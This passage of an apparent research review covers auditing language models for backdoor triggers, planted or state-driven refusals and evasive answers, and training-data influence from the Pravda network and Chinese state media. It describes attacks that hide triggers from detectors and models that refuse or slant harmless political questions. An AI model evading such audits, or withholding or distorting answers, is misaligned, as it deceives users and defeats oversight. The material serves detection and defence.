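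The method measures how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on each vocabulary token in the model's early layers. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular word, the effect on that word should be unusually large.

The raw measurements are almost useless, because every fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates what is normal for each token from about five clean fine-tuned models and converts the suspect's measurement *s* into a standard score:

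$$z = \frac{s - \text{mean in clean models}}{\text{standard deviation in clean models}}$$

In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. Of the 49,152 tokens, "ledger" had the highest standard score. An auditor could then test phrases containing that word.

The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method raised no false alarms on six clean models after a correction for how much each model had changed overall. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before creating these triggers, so the result doesn't come from adjusting the method to fit them.

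Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. The first avoided changing the layers that the method reads and disguised the gap. Recovery then failed on all 16 models, but the attack also destroyed the backdoor in some of them. The second trained the model to keep the measurement low, which hid the trigger in all eight models tested without weakening the backdoor. Both attacks require control over the training procedure, so someone who can only plant text couldn't use either.

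Model size is a greater obstacle for an auditor concerned with planted text. Khilar's evidence comes from a synthetic task and doesn't extend much above one billion parameters. Earlier methods, which only classify weights as clean or poisoned, have been less accurate on larger models. The measurement is also designed to detect a trigger made of particular tokens. Khilar didn't test it on task-level poisoning, where requests for a verse can be worded in many ways and no single token may stand out.

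## Auditing a finished model for withheld answers

An auditor can search a model's answers for "Calder" if the model promotes Calder printers, but has no such word to search for if it withholds answers about a fire risk in those printers. Searching for repeated strings, as *Localize-and-Detect* does, helps little because almost every model sometimes writes "I'm sorry" and the excuses in planted refusals can vary. Users are also unlikely to report a polite refusal, because it looks proper. An auditor therefore has to find which questions the model fails to answer, then decide whether there was a proper reason not to answer them.

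### What counts as a withheld answer

Refusals are the easiest form of withheld answer to count. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned refusals and refusals that the model writes itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned only the error "Content Exists Risk".

A model can also reply at length without giving the information, and an auditor who counts only refusals would record that reply as an answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Completely inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise, left out the key facts or made something up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for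 work on nuclear weapons.

It helps to write down beforehand what a proper answer must contain. For a question about Gao Yu, Pan and Xu required the model to say that she is a journalist and was arrested. Vague evasions are harder to grade. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), two people who graded 128 political answers agreed on every refusal but often disagreed about evasion (their agreement was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as people did. Graders should therefore assess answers on suspect and comparison topics together, without knowing which model wrote them.

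### Innocent causes to rule out

Safety training sometimes makes a model refuse harmless requests. Varying the tone of a question can help identify the cause of a refusal. Frank asked about each subject in four versions, from neutral to provocative. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only the more provocative versions, while Chinese models also refused plain questions such as what happened at Tiananmen Square. A refusal that depends on tone looks like a result of safety training. If the model refuses even the plainest question, the restriction probably covers the subject itself, though this doesn't show who added it.

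The developer or a government may have restricted the subject on purpose. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public AI services to keep out content it considers a threat to the state or social stability. According to Pan and Xu, providers must also pass a security assessment before release and retrain models to prevent illegal content. An auditor should read the developer's published policies and the law that applies to the developer before suspecting an outsider.

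A filter outside the model can also block the question or the answer. If the model files are available, the auditor can run the model without the provider's service. If a refusal then disappears, it probably came from a filter or system prompt. An auditor can't do this with a closed model. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted blocks by the platform that serves Alibaba's Qwen models as refusals. They say their experiments can't separate restrictions in the service from those in the model.

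Finally, the model may not know the answer. In some of the refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the model said it didn't know the politician. Asking repeatedly and in other languages can reveal whether a model has the facts. A detailed correct answer is good evidence that it does, but repeated refusals or false answers don't prove that it doesn't. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally told the truth. In Frank's tests, another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same subjects in Chinese.

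With access to the weights, an auditor can try suppressing the internal signal that marks a subject as sensitive, but this does not reliably recover withheld answers. In four models that Frank tested together, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 of 32. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention damaged the model's knowledge as well as its refusals. When asked about Tiananmen, the model described Pearl Harbor, an error that an auditor could easily mistake for ignorance.

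### A matched-question test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot withholds safety information about Calder printers. The auditor writes 20 questions that a chatbot should answer, such as whether the company has ever recalled a printer over a fire risk, and words each one three ways. The auditor then asks the same 60 questions about Calder's rival, Marlow. The two companies should be about equally well known, or the model may know less about one of them.

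The model refuses 18 of the 60 questions about Calder and 2 of the 60 about Marlow. If the company made no difference, the 20 refusals would fall at random among the 120 questions. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{20}\frac{\binom{60}{k}\binom{60}{20-k}}{\binom{120}{20}} \approx 0.00012$$

That is strong evidence if Calder was the only suspect. An auditor without a suspect might compare 200 subjects, and chance alone could make about ten of them look suspicious at the usual threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 200 subjects this gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the Calder result still passes. With 500 subjects, the threshold is 0.0001 and the result narrowly fails. The auditor can then write new questions about the few most suspicious subjects and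 correct only for those.

The calculation also assumes 60 independent answers, but three wordings of one question are likely to get the same response. Suppose the 18 Calder refusals came from only six questions, each refused in all three wordings, and the two Marlow refusals fell on two of those six. All six then have more refusals for Calder than for Marlow. The probability of all six leaning the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03, which fails the correction even for only two subjects. Answers to 60 different questions would be much better evidence.

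The same questions should also go to the base model and to models from other developers. These invented results would point to the fine-tuning:

| Model | Refusals about Calder | Refusals about Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 18 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Its base model | 3 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Another developer's model | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

If the base model also refused 18 questions about Calder, the cause would lie in an earlier stage of training. If unrelated models refused them too, a common safety rule would be a more likely explanation.

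The auditor should repeat the test in each language that users write in, because planted text may be in only one of them. The auditor should compare results only within a language, since general refusal rates differ between languages. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

### Political refusals as test cases

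Researchers can check this kind of test on released models that refuse political questions, because the cause of the restriction is known or suspected. Companies probably restrict the Chinese models to comply with the law, although the studies don't prove this. These cases are not poisoning by outsiders.

Liu and colleagues ran the most carefully matched test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The fictional version checks whether naming any place affects the result. These are the refusal rates in English for four models from each country:

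| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked to do the same for Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference.

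The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so a gap within one model doesn't identify the cause, and comparison with other models is still necessary. But comparing only their overall refusal rates is much less informative. Liu and colleagues tried this with political and nonpolitical harmful requests, and the Chinese models' extra refusals on political subjects could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The difference vanished when they left out two American models.

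Testing in only one language would have been misleading. The gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models often deflected in Chinese instead of refusing. They steered users to official channels or gave heavily qualified replies. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

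Pan and Xu repeated each of their 145 questions in 100 conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. The differences were much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability can't account for them. Missing training text could explain some of the gap, because decades of censorship have removed text about certain events from the Chinese web. But refusal rates differed less between languages than between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests missing text isn't the whole explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits a regulatory cause, but Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain its low rate.

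*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used a simpler comparison for 646 sensitive topics. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on each as a "social issue in China", then asked again without the words "in China". This is a weaker comparison than asking about a foreign city, because removing the country also makes the question vaguer.

Small samples often produce false results. Frank compared questions about China with parallel ones about other countries, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. A first screen with eight questions seemed to show unequal treatment in many models, but most of these effects disappeared with 32 questions. Of 38 models with usable results, four still had gaps above 20 percentage points, including Amazon's Nova. Four others had gaps of 10 to 20 points, which may be noise. For example, four refusals in 32 against none is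 a gap of 12.5 points, with a *p*-value of 0.11 on Fisher's test.

Frank also argues that refusals are no longer the main way that models withhold political information. The paper reports that refusals in the Qwen family fell from 25% to 0% while slanted answers increased. The evidence for that trend is thin, because the 25% was four of 16 questions in Chinese and an older Qwen model had refused only one. A separate review is more convincing. In it, people judged 94% of one Qwen model's answers in Chinese to be propaganda. The model had refused none of the questions, so an audit based on refusals would have passed it.

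The problem also occurs in models made outside China. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 both refused political content that had negligible malicious intent.

### Finding forbidden topics without a list

A matched test needs a suspect topic. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that searches for such topics automatically. It writes the beginning of the model's response, which leads the model to continue with a list of sensitive subjects. The crawler removes duplicates and uses each new subject to prompt for more. To check each subject, it has the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them. A subject counts as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.

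The separate check is essential because a model can list a subject that it would actually discuss. Rager and colleagues tested the whole method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published the data that taught it to refuse. The paper's summary says the crawler found 31 of 36 refused topics within 1,000 prompts, but its detailed results add up to 30. Directly asking the model what it wouldn't discuss found 28, with fewer prompts.

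The crawler was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found politically sensitive Chinese topics that direct questions missed. Rager and colleagues also used it on a version that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. That model showed little censorship, but the refusals returned when they compressed it by storing its parameters less precisely. An auditor should therefore test the exact version that people will use.

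DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, it skipped this step in 96% of the refusals. But 40% of the responses without reasoning weren't refusals. They included short harmless answers and long ones that followed the official Chinese position. Skipped reasoning is therefore a reason to read a response closely, but it doesn't prove that the model withheld something.

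Planted refusals may be harder for the crawler to find than these, though nobody has tested whether they are. The crawler relies on the model to name the forbidden subject, and a model that learned from a few dozen examples to refuse questions about one printer company might never list that company as sensitive.

### Comparing a model with a reference copy

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a way to search for unusual subjects without reading any answers. The method compares activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The auditor needs the suspect model's files and a reference model believed to be clean, ideally from the same family.

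The auditor first records the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary user requests. Fine-tuning then adjusts the reference model to reproduce them by reducing the average of

$$\sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the list of activations at layer *l* for request *x*. The reference learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary subjects. It doesn't learn a behaviour that none of those requests activates, so the two models should still differ when a request comes close to the hidden trigger.

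Next, both models process a wider set of requests, in this case 518 groups of ten. The auditor ranks the groups by how much the activations differ and converts each difference into a standard score. The auditor then questions the model about the subjects at the top of the list. Subjects related to the trigger can be enough to reveal it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about the books had a standard score of 3.3, even though they didn't activate the backdoor.

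The method gave clear signals for all eight backdoored models, with scores of 4.8 to 67 on requests that contained the trigger. Two of these models had been trained on preference data poisoned so that a secret phrase would switch off their safety rules. The method couldn't recover the phrase, but it ranked requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar harms highest, which showed that something had changed how the models handled refusals.

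The results on political censorship were weaker. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, with its base model as the reference, the group of sensitive Chinese topics ranked first and scored about 4.3. The paper also reports a second score, based on the angle between activations, as 5.0 in one place and 3.6 in another. The discrepancy matters because, if the scores of the 518 groups follow a normal distribution, the probability that at least one reaches 3.6 by chance is about 8%, compared with under 1% for 4.3. For a DeepSeek model, the group of sensitive Chinese topics scored 1.8, and none of the top ten groups was relevant.

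As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 2, and the Chinese topics scored below average. This suggests that the Qwen result came from that model's later training and isn't a general effect of turning a base model into a chatbot. In places the paper describes the restriction as deliberately installed, but it also correctly states that such a comparison can't establish intent.

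When an auditor is looking for withheld answers, sensitive subjects may rank highly even if nobody has tampered with either model, because independently trained chatbots handle refusals differently. In two tests, using a reference model from another family cut the average ranking score from 0.76 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect and chance gives 0.28. Like any comparison with a base model, the method can also miss a restriction that both models share. The models tested all had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers, which probably made the search easier than a real one.

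Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare unrelated models by training a separate program to break down both models' activations into recurring patterns, called features, with some features reserved for each model alone. Without needing a list of topics, this method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much the model censored its answers, so the feature was not merely correlated with censorship.

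In tests on artificial data, the reserved features found more of the real differences but usually produced more false alarms too. Real differences can also be innocent, such as the mechanism the same method found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a restriction a developer might well intend. Nobody appears to have tested either method on a model trained on planted data to refuse harmless questions.

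## Finding the cause of a slanted answer and choosing a remedy

An audit may show that a chatbot repeats a false claim but not why. The claim may come from a page the chatbot retrieved or from the model's training. The remedies differ, so an auditor needs to find the cause before choosing one.

The Pravda network shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a slanted answer. Its websites mostly translate and republish pro-Kremlin articles in bulk. Chatbots sometimes cite these websites, but researchers disagree about what the citations show, and nobody has yet demonstrated that the network changed a trained model.

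### Five checks, cheapest first

The cheapest check is to repeat the question with web search off, in a fresh account without memory. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 15 of 50 answers with search on and in none of 50 with search off. If search made no difference and the true rate were 30%, the chance of getting 50 clean answers would be

$$0.7^{50} \approx 0.00000002$$

so the claim almost certainly came from retrieved pages. If the rate stays near 30%, the cause is probably in the model or in the provider's instructions to it. This check is less useful for recent events, because a model that finished training before the event has learned nothing about it.

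If the claim persists, the auditor can test whether a model has memorised an article that contains it by giving the model the article's opening and comparing the continuation with the original. A base model without fine-tuning is best for this because it continues the text, whereas a chatbot may comment on the passage or refuse. Even a model that predicted each next token correctly half the time would reproduce 50 tokens in a row with a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the training data included the article or a copy of it. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the article was absent, since models memorise only some of their training text.

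The next step is to look for the source in crawl archives. Anyone can search Common Crawl by web address and see when its crawler copied a page. The copy has to predate the model's training cutoff, and the auditor should open it to check that it contains the article text, because some stored pages don't. Also searching for distinctive sentences can reveal copies on other sites.

Comparing answers across languages can help narrow down the cause. If a model gives the slanted answer only in Russian, Russian training text is a likely cause. Web search has to stay off for this comparison too, because search systems use different sources in different languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined how three AI search systems cited each country's own news outlets. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of these citations when users asked in the country's language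 and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of this gap, and a separate test that counted each of ten countries once found no significant preference for state-controlled outlets.

The most expensive check is to train copies of a small model with and without the suspect material. The copy without it should get an equal amount of other text on the same subjects. Otherwise, a difference between the copies might only reflect extra training text about a subject such as Ukraine. If only the copy trained on the suspect material is slanted, that shows the material can cause the slant. It doesn't prove that the material caused the slant in a commercial model, which had different training data and fine-tuning.

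### How often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It concluded that the network was grooming language models. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers. They also say it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and didn't properly separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

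Their own audit, which the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* published in October 2025, found a much lower rate. On one day in April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They did this from Manchester and from Bern, with four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, which gives

$$13 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 = 416 \text{ answers}$$

Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Another three were about well-known falsehoods that major news organisations had already debunked, and the other five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, often with names and places that nobody else had reported.

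Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support a falsehood. Most of the others cautioned that the claim was unverified or associated it with disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly called the cited site a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects about which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts based on obscure Pravda stories. The three well-known falsehoods produced none, although an even spread would have given them about eight. Someone who asks an ordinary question about the war is therefore unlikely to get an answer based on Pravda, at least from these chatbots.

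Most of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from how each team chose its prompts and counted the results. Nobody can settle this without NewsGuard's full prompts. The lower figure is better documented, but it comes from 13 questions in English, and repeating each one 32 times doesn't broaden the sample.

Data voids and grooming can also both contribute to a slanted answer. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it means to, and a chatbot that searches on one of those subjects may then find little else. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a publisher trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin articles regardless of what Western media have covered. That is a fair argument about the network's strategy, but the strategy doesn't change how influential its pages are when a void exists.

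The audit can't show what the models learned in training, because these chatbots could search the web. Its results suggest that Pravda citations explain few of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, while Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda. If the four answers that used a Pravda link as support are among the 21, the other 17 supported a falsehood without using such a link. The false claims in those 17 could have come from other web pages or from training, or the models could have made them up. Repeating the prompts with search off would have helped to separate these causes.

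### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl, a source of training data, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's settings helped, because they direct crawlers to a sitemap, a file that lists its pages. Most websites that want search traffic do the same, so a sitemap doesn't prove that a publisher is targeting language models.

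Forty thousand pages is a tiny part of an archive that adds about 2 billion every month, and filters would remove many of them. Olmo 3's final training mix kept one crawled document in 80, and the reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passed 8.7% of ordinary pages. At those rates, between 500 and 3,500 of the Pravda pages would survive, although English news articles probably pass more often than the average crawled page. That is too few to outweigh the honest coverage of a major event, but it could be enough to outweigh the handful of other pages about an obscure claim.

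DFRLab tested what the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had memorised. When given the first sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model completed the rest almost word for word. The article repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored the article at least 17 times that year, which may explain why the model memorised it.

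The result doesn't apply to the Pravda network. Llama 3.1's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl began copying the English site in large amounts. DFRLab chose the model because developers rarely release base models that large, though it acknowledges the model is about two generations old. So it is still unknown whether any model has learned Pravda's text, but DFRLab predicts that the growing collection of that text will "almost certainly" skew future answers.

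The same test found less evidence that the model had memorised articles from two other influence operations. In 2023, Common Crawl stored nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a long-running Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but the model couldn't complete any of the articles that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

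The reason for failure is clearer with Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its websites use scripts to load their articles, so the stored pages that DFRLab opened lacked the articles, much as the advertising slots that Graf and colleagues examined were empty.

Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases as ordinary text, and the model completed one of these, about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word. But press releases appear on many websites at once, and DFRLab credits its copy to PR Newswire, a commercial distributor. The test shows that the model was trained on the text, but not that it was trained on the Glassbridge copy. To identify the source, an auditor has to rule out the other copies or find a version with wording that appears on only one site.

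### Six studies of state media

Researchers have applied more of the five checks to Chinese state media than to Pravda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

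In study 1, researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match when they shared so many that one had probably copied from the other, or both had copied from a third. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official addresses would have missed most of them.

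In Study 2, Waight and colleagues tested whether five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave the models the first ten words of each 20-word phrase, and the models supplied the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX no more often, which suggests that the companies' training data contained a lot of state-coordinated text. The rates alone would be hard to interpret, because a model can guess some political slogans.

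In Study 3, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news about the same subjects from the same dates, or on other Chinese web text. They then gave each version ordinary English fine-tuning and compared its answers with the original model's on 144 questions about China. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also raised this share, but by less.

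One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, and so did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and called China a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer written characters with Chinese.

In study 4, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into a single language. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers, the figures for China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company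 showed the bigger gap.

Study 5 repeated this with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversation logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The same gap appeared in all the commercial models.

Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably the models tended to describe its government in the local language, relative to English. This is only a correlation, and countries with a less free press differ from the others in many other ways. Waight and colleagues repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models available at publication and report that the results held.

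Together, the studies are strong evidence that state media affects the answers, but they don't measure how much of the gap it causes. Even without a government script, people who write about China in Chinese may be more favourable than people who write about it in English, and the ordinary web text in study 3 did push the model in that direction. Censorship could also contribute by removing critical pages that would have balanced the rest. The best evidence that the government's wording itself matters is that the scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on the same events.

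### State media across languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) shows how common state media is in other languages. Its dataset contains 118 million articles extracted from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. The sources include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

In the English data, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent state media nearly disappeared from the data. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives a rise from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages for controlled outlets and a fall from 0.22% to 0.01% for independent ones. Li and colleagues trace the sharp shift after 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers.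 The size of the rise also depends on the labels, which apply each outlet's 2025 status to every year. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media makes up far more of the text in some smaller languages. It accounts for 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and well over half of the Uyghur share comes from controlled outlets. In Norwegian Nynorsk the share is 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always indicate a problem.

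For Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, which seems to conflict with the 1.64% in study 1. The difference probably arises because Li and colleagues searched for the addresses of state outlets, while Waight and colleagues searched for the wording wherever it appeared. Only 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The datasets and definitions differ, so the close agreement may be luck, but an auditor can still miss a lot by searching for addresses alone.

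Articles can also recur within a dataset. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, and removing them across the whole collection would cut the 118 million articles to 58 million. An article that stays online for years can therefore appear in the training data many times, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues compare how state media reaches models to data poisoning, but believe the effect so far has been unintentional. Chinese newspapers printed scripted articles for Chinese readers, and many did so before chatbots existed. Data poisoning requires someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, so by that definition the articles aren't data poisoning.

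A wider definition of an attack would include too much. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models through the vaccination schedules they publish. A health ministry that posts its schedule online has not attacked a model, even though its text affects the answers in the same way.

A publisher's intent matters for accusing or penalizing it, but much less to a developer, who has to decide whether the model's answer is accurate and fair and has the same remedies either way. Intent is also hard to establish from the text. DFRLab considers the Pravda network "almost certainly" aimed at language models, while Alyukov and colleagues see it as an aggregator that republishes whatever pro-Kremlin sources produce. Contracts and internal documents would be better evidence of intent than anything in a crawl archive.

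### Campaigns aimed at chatbots in 2026

Such documents exist for one recent campaign. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) describes a website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days of August. According to Ynet's *124 reports in nine days*, the site named no staff, and almost every headline was a question a user might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

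The production company Piro registered the site with the US Justice Department as material it distributed for the Israeli government. Gokmen (2026), in *Israel creates fake think tank in apparent bid to influence AI chatbots*, notes that a disclaimer on the site also disclosed the government's role. Arab News' *Israel-funded campaign used fake US think tank to influence AI chatbots* reports that a contract for the wider campaign called for websites that would produce "GPT framing results" in chatbot conversations. A co-founder of Piro has said the company's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Israel's foreign ministry has previously denied running influence operations in the United States.

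The contract wording shows an aim to influence chatbots, but none of these reports measures an effect on one. The site used technology meant to make AI services more likely to cite its pages, which suggests retrieval as the route of influence. *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots* (Cakirtekin, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks training data may be the more important target, because a chatbot that learned a narrative in training won't cite its source. A model that finished training before August 2026 can't have learned from the site.

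A future model could learn a slant from the Hanover reports. At roughly four tokens for every three words, they contain about 750,000 tokens, more than the 520,000 that were enough to shift the brand preference of Graf and colleagues' largest base model. But those 520,000 tokens were short answers that all promoted one brand over one rival, while the Hanover reports cover dozens of questions. The reports also sit on a single domain, so any developer who has read the news about them can exclude them.

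A Reddit group's posts led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to falsely announce Donald Trump's death. AdNews reported in August that the answer appeared to have been corrected, which fits an error from retrieved posts much better than one from training data. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the content was clearly satire. Readers can see that, but a search system that extracts one sentence from a post may omit the context that makes the satire clear.

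### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Result of the checks | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The slant disappears with search off | Retrieved pages | Block the site and add better sources |
| It persists with search off but not when the auditor runs the model files directly | System prompt or filter | Change the provider's settings |
| It persists in the model files | Training | Fine-tune on correct answers, then clean the data for the next model |
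| It persists in only one language | Training text in that language | The same, with examples in that language |

If the slanted answer comes from retrieval, DFRLab recommends blocking the offending domain from the chatbot's searches. This is quick, and the auditor can test it immediately by asking the same questions again. It works less well against a network with as many sites as Pravda, and it may miss copies of the articles on other sites.

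Blocking also doesn't fill a data void. If the only page on a subject disappears from the results, the chatbot may turn to another unreliable page or make something up. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query has few reliable results, and that they work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects before false stories appear.

Mixing sources from several sides can make a chatbot's answers more consistent across languages without making them more correct. Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles before asking them 720 questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. Answers in different languages agreed more when the articles came from all the countries with a claim than when they came from only one. But the mixed articles also produced the English answers that agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's standard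 of accuracy.

Claims that a model learned in training are harder to remove, but several experiments show that retraining the model in full isn't always necessary. Developers can try unlearning, which means further training to remove a behaviour while keeping the rest of the model intact. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their language-switching backdoor this way, and Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 showed little political censorship. DFRLab writes that full retraining, at great expense, is the only remedy, but doesn't support this with a test.

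In experiments from 2026, later training removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in their largest model, but it did not remove the high-dose backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Neither team was trying to unlearn a behaviour it had identified, so these experiments tested routine training rather than targeted unlearning.

Targeted fine-tuning suits a false claim that users have reported, but a backdoor that nobody has found gives the developer nothing to target. Refusals that returned when researchers compressed Perplexity's model suggest that fine-tuning may also suppress a behaviour without removing it. In study 3, the pro-government slant persisted in Chinese after fine-tuning in English, so correcting a claim only in English may not remove it in Chinese or Russian.

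None of these experiments tried to remove a political narrative from a large commercial model. A narrative contains many related claims, and correcting one may leave the others in place. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it's hard to remove particular training influences without damaging the model. DFRLab may therefore be right that full retraining is the only way to be sure the material has no effect. But a developer who needs to correct a single known falsehood should try a few thousand corrective examples first.

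The result is easy to measure if the developer also has a clean model for comparison:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{rate before} - \text{rate after}}{\text{rate before} - \text{rate in clean model}}$$

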